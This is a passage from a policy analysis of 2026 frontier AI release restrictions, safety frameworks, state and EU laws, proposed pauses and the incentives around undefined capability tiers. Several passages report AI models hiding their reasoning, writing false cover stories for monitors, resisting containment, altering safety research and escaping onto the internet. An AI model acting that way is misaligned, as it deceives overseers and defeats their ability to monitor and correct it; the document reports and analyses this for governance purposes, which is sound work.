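In 2026 the public had to wait for several finished models, but only one of these restrictions resulted from a safety framework. Anthropic chose to impose two of the others, and the US government was responsible for the rest.

| Model | Restriction | How long it lasted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Selected partners only, for cybersecurity work | About two months, until a successor with more safeguards | Anthropic's discretion |
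| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Offline for all customers | 19 days for Fable 5; some partners regained Mythos 5 sooner | Government order |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | About 20 companies only | OpenAI expected a matter of weeks | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Advanced cyber functions for vetted users only | Open-ended, with access widening in stages | OpenAI's framework |
| New Anthropic models (November) | No general release; limited staff use of one model | Until Anthropic is satisfied with its safeguards | Anthropic's discretion |

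Astra counts as a framework case because OpenAI's framework prohibits releasing a Critical model without sufficient safeguards, and restricting those functions was one of the safeguards.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Because this ability is as useful for repairing software as for attacking it, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*.

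Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed the model for risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The card covers hacking, Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model, in a separate part.

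Some readers took the footnote as proof that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* thought this too pessimistic, since Anthropic might have meant only that the model posed one specific threat, not that it was too powerful in general. That is a fair reading of the footnote, but it still means the policy did not cover the most dangerous thing Anthropic's newest model could do. OpenAI, which tracks cybersecurity as a category, would have had to consider whether a model with the same test results was Critical.

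When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, its policy requires it to publish an explanation of how the new model changes the report's analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argued that the company missed the policy's deadline for this explanation.

In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic had therefore kept this level of ability from the public until it had safeguards for it, which is how a non-deployment commitment is supposed to work. No rule required this, so the case counts against the view that companies hold back their best models only when they have to. But the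 lack of a rule also left Anthropic free to set no standard for the new safeguards, or to release the model without them.

### The export-control order

The government soon withdrew both new models. US export controls normally apply to published categories of goods and technology. The Commerce Department can also require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter, without first making a public rule.

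Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic on 12 June. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can legally count as an export even within the United States, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

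Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline the same day. The order concerned only foreigners' access, but a public service cannot quickly check its users' nationality, so American customers lost access too.

The legal basis appears to have been section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). That section covers exports that foreign military intelligence might use. This is consistent with Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which reported that officials feared such use by China, Russia or other countries of concern. But the News Times article, also based on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary.

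Lutnick's order also stretched the law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of rules written for transfers of sensitive technology, because it applied them to the use of a model. Customers who use Fable 5 never receive its weights. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

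By 27 June the department had dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It then lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to proactively look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government.

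The restriction came from the department's order, not from a voluntary commitment. Anthropic had assessed the models under its own policy and released them. The department was concerned about who might use them, which no capability threshold measures, and Anthropic could not end the restriction by deciding that its safeguards were good enough. This appeals to anyone who doubts that a company will enforce its own rules. The order took effect within hours, and the company had to comply whether or not it agreed.

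But the government did not publish the order, and no developer could have known in advance what would trigger one. The public can learn from even a vague framework which dangers the company is supposed to watch for. The order gave other developers little reason to build better safeguards, because they could not tell whether better ones would have prevented it.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While most of Anthropic's customers were still cut off, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small set of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

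OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies a preview of GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government, which makes it sound as if officials were merely informed.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That seems legally correct, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order. The administration was also still building a voluntary framework for testing new models. But the request came less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to expect something similar if it refused.

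The Preparedness Framework does not explain the delay either. OpenAI called GPT-5.6's protections its most robust so far, said it had spent several weeks attacking them, and planned to make the model generally available within weeks. The restriction belongs with the government cases because officials proposed it and had a say in who got access, even though OpenAI could in principle have declined.

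### Models that stay inside the company

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released its strongest models. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

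The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence that stronger models exist. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Staff disagree about what to do with such models. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. A third proposal is for companies to keep their most capable models in-house and sell only products built on them, for example in science and mathematics.

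Keeping a model internal mainly addresses misuse by customers. A spy can still steal the weights, and the company can still use the model to speed up its own research. A model with goals of its own may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it, because staff give it access to code, training runs and safety experiments that customers couldn't provide. Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview gives the example of a model that alters the results of AI safety research. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that several forms of misalignment were more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through outside use. Unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's September escape.

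A company also learns less from a model that few people use. Anthropic had to base its bug bounty programme and its tracking of real attackers on its generally available models because few people could use Mythos Preview.

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model and on the same day that it dropped its pause commitment. Before doing so, it spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems. This was an improvement, since Anthropic had never held such a review before, but a day was too short to find every problem. Anthropic later reported problematic actions by early internal versions, and it found flaws in its safety processes only after staff had been using the model.

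Neither company's framework bars staff from using a model just because it is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic must cover its riskiest internal models in its Risk Reports, and the August report describes a review before internal deployment. These duties require Anthropic to assess and explain, and its two remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse apply inside the company only at Critical, although the review it added in November now comes before any staff use.

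METR's original proposal was stricter because its deployment limits also covered internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point in response to the Axios report, saying that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Six days after that report, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had restricted both kinds of use. According to Johnson, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei presented these steps as voluntary. The pause may overlap with the policy, which promises protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as ASL-3, but Amodei did not cite that promise as the reason.

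Johnson also described a six-week delay to the release, but the delay was to training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. No incident or framework rule forced this 2026 postponement. Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

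Another of Amodei's measures restricts internal use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The restriction does not appear to cover safety research.

The wait could matter more than a six-week delay in training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to compare them. In the model's forecast, if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the second figure is slightly too low, and any such forecast is very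 uncertain, but the reasoning is sound. A company that postpones a training run can continue its research and prepare the next run with its best existing models, whereas the wait temporarily takes its newest model out of that work.

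## Laws and joint proposals for a binding pause

Amodei called Anthropic's November measures voluntary, and every pause in training so far has been a company's own decision. But California law and European Union rules now require the largest developers to have a safety framework, and New York will from January 2027. These rules make it riskier for a company to ignore its framework, but mostly leave the contents up to the company.

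### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that made it similar to the Californian law.

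The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
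|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | Much the same | Follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary |
| Thresholds | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Much the same | Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Safeguards | Describe the approach to them | Much the same | Outline what each tier would need |
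| Changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Much the same | Record what changed and why, and inform the AI Office |
| Stopping | No rule | No rule | Continue development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

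New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that rule.

A company could probably satisfy California's law by writing that it will choose safeguards for its top tier once a model reaches that tier. The EU Code is more demanding. A signatory that named a tier and promised details "in a future update", as Anthropic did with ASL-4, would struggle to show that it had outlined the safeguards. But an outline can be short, and the public may see only a summary of it.

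The Code also contains the only pause rule of the three, and it covers training. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the European Commission can dispute them. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so if the Commission told a company to stop training an unreleased model, the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

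A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe but only up to $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine is probably far less than the company would lose by delaying a release.

### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI responded to the Californian and European rules with its Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026. It covers disasters starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

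OpenAI set three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The top tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons largely repeat the definitions of Critical, so Astra's hacking ability would put it in the top tier here too. But OpenAI does not include the instruction to halt development. If the remaining risk is too high, it promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards. It also says that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which implies that other models may not be. Google's framework suggests a halt in much the same way.

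OpenAI does not list the safeguards each tier would need. It describes this document as the public summary of its framework for the EU, so the AI Office may have an unpublished list.

OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for self-improvement. A model in the highest exploratory tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI could have trouble recognising such a model, since monitoring it would by definition be unreliable.

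### Deleting a halt clause

Suppose OpenAI wanted to delete the sentence in its Preparedness Framework that calls for a halt at Critical.

If that sentence were in the framework OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, the company could still lawfully delete it, but would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official has to approve it. OpenAI could therefore delete the sentence and resume training weeks before explaining the change. Anthropic's own policy was stricter, because it required Anthropic to publish a change before acting on it.

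OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Californian law, but the halt clause is in the other document. OpenAI could therefore argue that it owed California no explanation for deleting the clause. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as Williams and Freund note. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, it published the new policy and its reasons together, so it would have met the 30-day rule if the rule had applied.

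OpenAI has an ordinary reason for keeping two documents. It notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds. But this leaves the promise to halt outside the document that California requires OpenAI to follow.

Keeping the clause and secretly ignoring it would be legally riskier than openly deleting it. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and that ban could apply to a voluntary document too. This encourages honesty, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against making firm promises.

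In Europe, OpenAI would have to record any change to its EU framework and tell the AI Office why it made the change. It would still have to stop if it judged the risk unacceptable, because the Code requires it. To escape that duty, OpenAI would have to leave the Code and find another way to show that it complied with the AI Act.

### A waiting period for new models

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause at any particular threshold.

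In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block releases, internal use and training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

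His most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors. A model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

This avoids one weakness of the AI R&D thresholds, because nobody has to prove that research has sped up before the wait begins. But someone still has to decide which models are significantly more capable. If a company made ten small upgrades instead of one large one, a loose definition might exempt them all.

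Lifland generously assumed that the rule would cover every improvement from January 2027. In the forecasting model he used, this delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to run its course. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Lifland's estimate of the delay is much lower, partly because staff would continue their research with the previous model during each wait. The company would lose only the extra help that the new model could have given.

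Häggström compared the 14-day version that Anthropic adopted for itself to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland also favours a pause, but he thinks the experiment is good practice. He is probably right, because a company that has never kept its newest model out of research is unlikely to know how to do so for three months.

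### A shared limit on training

OpenAI's chief scientist wants companies to agree on a trigger. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted frameworks such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, but he did not say where the bars should be. Until such bars were mandated, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

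On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed a way to measure progress towards them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, the average of −log *p* over a long passage, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the right token rose from about 37% to 45%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50%, but does not know what they will be.

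Pachocki proposed that developers commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone". His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Unlike most thresholds in the frameworks, this limit would be a number. But he did not choose the number, and he left the safeguard to be defined later.

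The measurement also depends on how each developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 1,000. A model that divides the passage into 1,250 tokens averages 0.80, while one that divides it into 1,450 averages 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Developers could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens and by using the same test passages.

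A harder problem is that perplexity measures the first stage of training, and developers can improve a model a great deal afterwards. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap pushed companies to put more effort into later training.

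OpenAI endorsed the general idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared safety checks at a series of thresholds, and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the limits would change as confidence in safety improved and human abilities grew. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

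That is too harsh for a document that OpenAI presents as a starting point, and one company could hardly set limits for a whole industry. But OpenAI could have proposed a figure for others to dispute. It had already published its own perplexity scores, and it knew how far monitorability had declined in Astra.

### The bills in Congress

A law could require companies to accept limits that they would not agree to among themselves. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

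Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. It is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

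These proposals would mainly shift responsibility for completing the definitions from the companies to a regulator. This matters because a regulator has no model of its own to release. But it would face the same scientific uncertainty as the companies and depend on them for much of its evidence.

None of the three is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. Parekh notes in *AI* (2026) that Democrats will then control both houses. They may be more willing to regulate, but Terry writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals have met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

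### Antitrust law

Anthropic argues that pausing alone achieves little while rivals keep developing, but an agreement among companies to pause together might be illegal. US antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict trade unreasonably, and an agreement to delay better products could count as such a restriction.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In their defence, the companies can point out that Anthropic declined to join OpenAI's pause in August. Supporting the same policy in public is also different from agreeing to carry it out.

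Good intentions would not necessarily protect an agreement to pause under antitrust law. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Courts are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, whose benefits they weigh against the harm to competition. A common test for monitorability would therefore be easier to defend than a common date for stopping.

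Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement between companies to pause development, but companies may lobby together for legislation. If Congress imposed a waiting period, they would not need to agree on one. Antitrust law also does not stop a company from pausing by itself.

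### Checking on rivals

A company that stops needs to know that its rivals have stopped too. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on evidence about its competitors, and it admits it will often lack that evidence. Outsiders would find a waiting period especially hard to check, because a company could break it by letting its researchers use a model they already have.

Evaluators inside each company could examine records of how staff use new models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If the same independent body worked at every company, it could report on each one's compliance with the rules without passing commercial secrets between competitors, which would also reduce the antitrust risk. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would instead agree on ways to check one another's safety claims, which would require more trust between them.

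Checking China's compliance would be harder still. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic law would not be enough. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he would keep restricting its access to advanced chips. The restrictions could give American companies more time to slow down, though they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

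### The charge of regulatory capture

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that an outright race was dangerous but objected to letting Amodei decide how to slow it, because Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public.

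A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gave critics some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and that the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

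Those two positions are hard to explain as an attempt to shield Anthropic. The waiting period would also set back the leading company most, because it would have to keep the best model out of research while its rivals could catch up. Testing and reporting rules are easier to explain that way, since a rich company can afford them more easily than a small one. Lawmakers can limit that advantage by exempting smaller developers, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold.

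## Whether undefined tiers keep the costly triggers out of reach

Critics of undefined tiers claim that leaving the top tier unfinished makes a developer less likely to pause, because the gap gives it an easy way to avoid pausing once a dangerous model exists. An example of a company that had a vague tier and never paused does not prove this. The company may never have had a model that dangerous, or it might have avoided pausing just as easily under a finished rule.

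### Four ways a trigger can fail

A costly trigger can fail because the developer never defines its threshold. xAI no longer publishes any thresholds, Microsoft has none for loss of control, and OpenAI moved self-replication and long-range autonomy into categories without levels. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for the hacking ability that led the company to withhold Mythos Preview.

A developer can also define a threshold but never determine that a model has crossed it. The thresholds for automated AI research are the most likely examples. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold only after removing most of the consequences of doing so, and OpenAI placed Astra below its High level when a reasonable outsider could have concluded from the same evidence that the model had reached it.

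Some developers determine whether a model has reached a threshold but write the safeguard standard after the model exists, when they already know which protections they have. OpenAI did this with Astra, and Google plans to do it for every threshold. Meta and Microsoft have left much of their standards for later. Anthropic could have done the same for ASL-4 under its 2025 deadline.

A developer can also change a rule before it applies. Anthropic changed its original deadline for ASL-4 and its pause commitment, and it dropped an insider-security requirement just before releasing Claude Opus 4. OpenAI moved help for amateurs making known weapons from Critical to High. xAI deleted its numerical limits, and Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", though the new text may bind it about as tightly as the old. Google's 2024 framework, quoted in Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments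 for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), said that if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, Google would "put on hold further deployment or development" or add other controls. Google no longer says that it would halt development.

The criticism that undefined tiers keep pause commitments from being triggered does not apply to Amazon, which never promised to stop training. It also does not apply to OpenAI's second training pause, which followed a model's escape onto the internet in September, or to Anthropic's November delay of its next training run, because neither company was acting on a capability threshold.

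Rule changes seem to have done more damage than missing definitions. A company can change even a finished rule, as happened with the insider-security requirement. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka recalled predicting the larger change. He had told Anthropic's staff that security against state hackers was unachievable and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. If missing definitions matter, it is probably because they make it easier to change a rule or to write a standard late.

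### What a gap is worth to the developer

A small model shows how this could work. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer loses *v* for each week of a pause, and the pause lasts *w* weeks. Openly breaking a finished rule does the developer harm *B*, through lost trust, departing staff and perhaps legal trouble. Filling in or rewriting an unfinished rule does less harm, *R*, because critics can't point to a written rule that the developer broke. Let *v* = 100, *w* = 6, *B* = 1,000 and *R* = 200.

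| | Cost of pausing | Cost of carrying on | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished rule | 6 × 100 = 600 | 1,000 (breaks the rule) | Pauses |
| Unfinished rule | 6 × 100 = 600 | 200 (rewrites the rule) | Rewrites the rule and carries on |

The developer has the same model and the same commercial interests in both rows. A finished rule can enforce any pause shorter than ten weeks (*B* ÷ *v*), while an unfinished one can enforce only pauses shorter than two weeks (*R* ÷ *v*).

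Neither rule could enforce a year-long pause, which would cost 5,200. This is a problem for the strict reading of an empty tier, under which a company waits as long as the science takes. Even with the definition finished, a company would wait that long only if breaking the rule cost more than five times as much.

So far the developer has cared only about money and reputation, but many people at these companies also fear what their models could do. Let *h* be the harm the developer expects from carrying on without adequate safeguards, measured by how much the developer itself minds it. The developer now loses *R* + *h* by carrying on under an unfinished rule, so it pauses if 200 + *h* is more than 600, that is, if *h* is above 400. If *h* is above 600, it pauses even without a rule.

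For a six-week pause, finishing the rule changes the outcome only when the developer's fear is below 400. A more frightened company will stop anyway. The public needs the rule for cases where the company should be frightened enough to stop but isn't. Those cases may be common, because *h* includes only the harm that the developer minds, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

Whether a developer accepts a longer pause depends on both the rule and how much harm the developer fears (*h*). A 20-week pause costs 2,000. The developer accepts it under a finished rule if *h* is above 1,000, but under an unfinished rule only if *h* is above 1,800. A developer whose *h* falls between those figures would therefore pause if the definition were in place, but won't while it is missing.

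The model leaves out two ways a developer with a finished rule can escape it. One is to amend the rule in advance, by the proper procedure, at a cost somewhere between *R* and *B*. If that cost is 500, the developer amends the rule to avoid a pause costing 600, and the finished definition has achieved nothing. Amending has a real cost, but Anthropic was able to bear it. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and describes the process as long and effortful. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, wrote afterwards that AI companies promising an expensive safety measure "renege as soon as the bill comes due".

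The developer can also decline to find that the model is over the threshold. If outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the truth, and discovery costs the developer 1,000, the same as breaking the rule, then denial costs 300 on average, half the 600 cost of pausing. Denial costs more than pausing only if the chance of discovery is above 60%, and a detailed safeguard standard doesn't raise that chance.

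Clear wording does not guarantee that *B* is large either. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit its risk scorecards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that the company ignored the commitment, and the 2025 version of the framework dropped it.

### The case for leaving a tier unfinished

Karnofsky has made the case for flexibility at greatest length, but he also helped METR develop the original idea, and his 2024 essay gives one of the most exact thresholds anyone has proposed. He describes an if-then commitment as having the form "if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place", with a delay if they are not. In his example, the model advises someone with a college education, about $50,000, six months and no deep expertise. It crosses the threshold if that person would then have, say, a better than 10% chance of making and releasing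 a catastrophic weapon.

Even so, he called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and protections might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also expected that nobody was yet studying some of the most important risks. A developer writing detailed protections in 2023 for the models of 2026 would have had to guess how those models would fail.

A wrong guess does harm because people then work to satisfy it. Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard led it to focus on preventing theft of its model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from a lot of dull, general security work that would have helped against many more threats. He also says that when staff find a rule unreasonable, they start following its wording rather than its purpose.

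A rigid rule can also distort the findings that are supposed to trigger it. In his essay on the rewrite, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" under the old policy. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it. His account is valuable because he worked on the policy from inside and had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in it.

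The evidence may also stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that had paused development at the first doubt would have spent those months trying to persuade others of a danger it could not demonstrate. Karnofsky expected this to look like crying wolf and to help rivals raise money and recruit.

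The company eventually abandons such a rule, and he fears that people then lose faith in safety policies generally. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, favoured releasing early versions and improving them, much as companies do with products. On that approach, an empty tier is the part of the draft that nobody knows how to write yet. Drake Thomas of Anthropic reached a similar view from experience, saying that "specifying crisp thresholds years in advance in a sensible way was extremely hard". He considered it a partial success that companies had learned this through voluntary policies before any government wrote the thresholds into law.

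Google's official reason for waiting and Anthropic's objection to rigid lists of controls are versions of the same argument. OpenAI did not make this argument about Astra, but it could have, because in August it learned things it could hardly have written down in April 2025.

Part of Karnofsky's account also fits poorly with the critics' view. People at Anthropic generally understood ASL-4 to require protection against state attackers, and he saw no plausible way to provide it in time without something like a pause of several years. Anthropic then deleted the tier instead of filling it with an easy standard. In the model's terms, *R* was not small for Anthropic, perhaps because a weak ASL-4 would have embarrassed it in front of its own staff.

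### What the gap did to preparation

This is a good argument against writing detailed specifications years in advance, but a weaker one for writing nothing. Some of the evidence against writing nothing comes from Karnofsky himself.

He credits the old policy with resistance to jailbreaks that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Production engineers then had to fit them into their systems, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and the partners who sell access to Claude had to run them too. Most of these people had other priorities, but they cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership backed it. Habryka doubts that the result is worth much. He guesses that about ten hours of effort will still jailbreak any model, but says he has spent only a few hours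 on the question.

Karnofsky writes that the urgency and focus disappeared with ASL-4. The goals were "daunting and abstract", and the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste resources and small improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He attributes this to the difficulty of the goals, and thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record.

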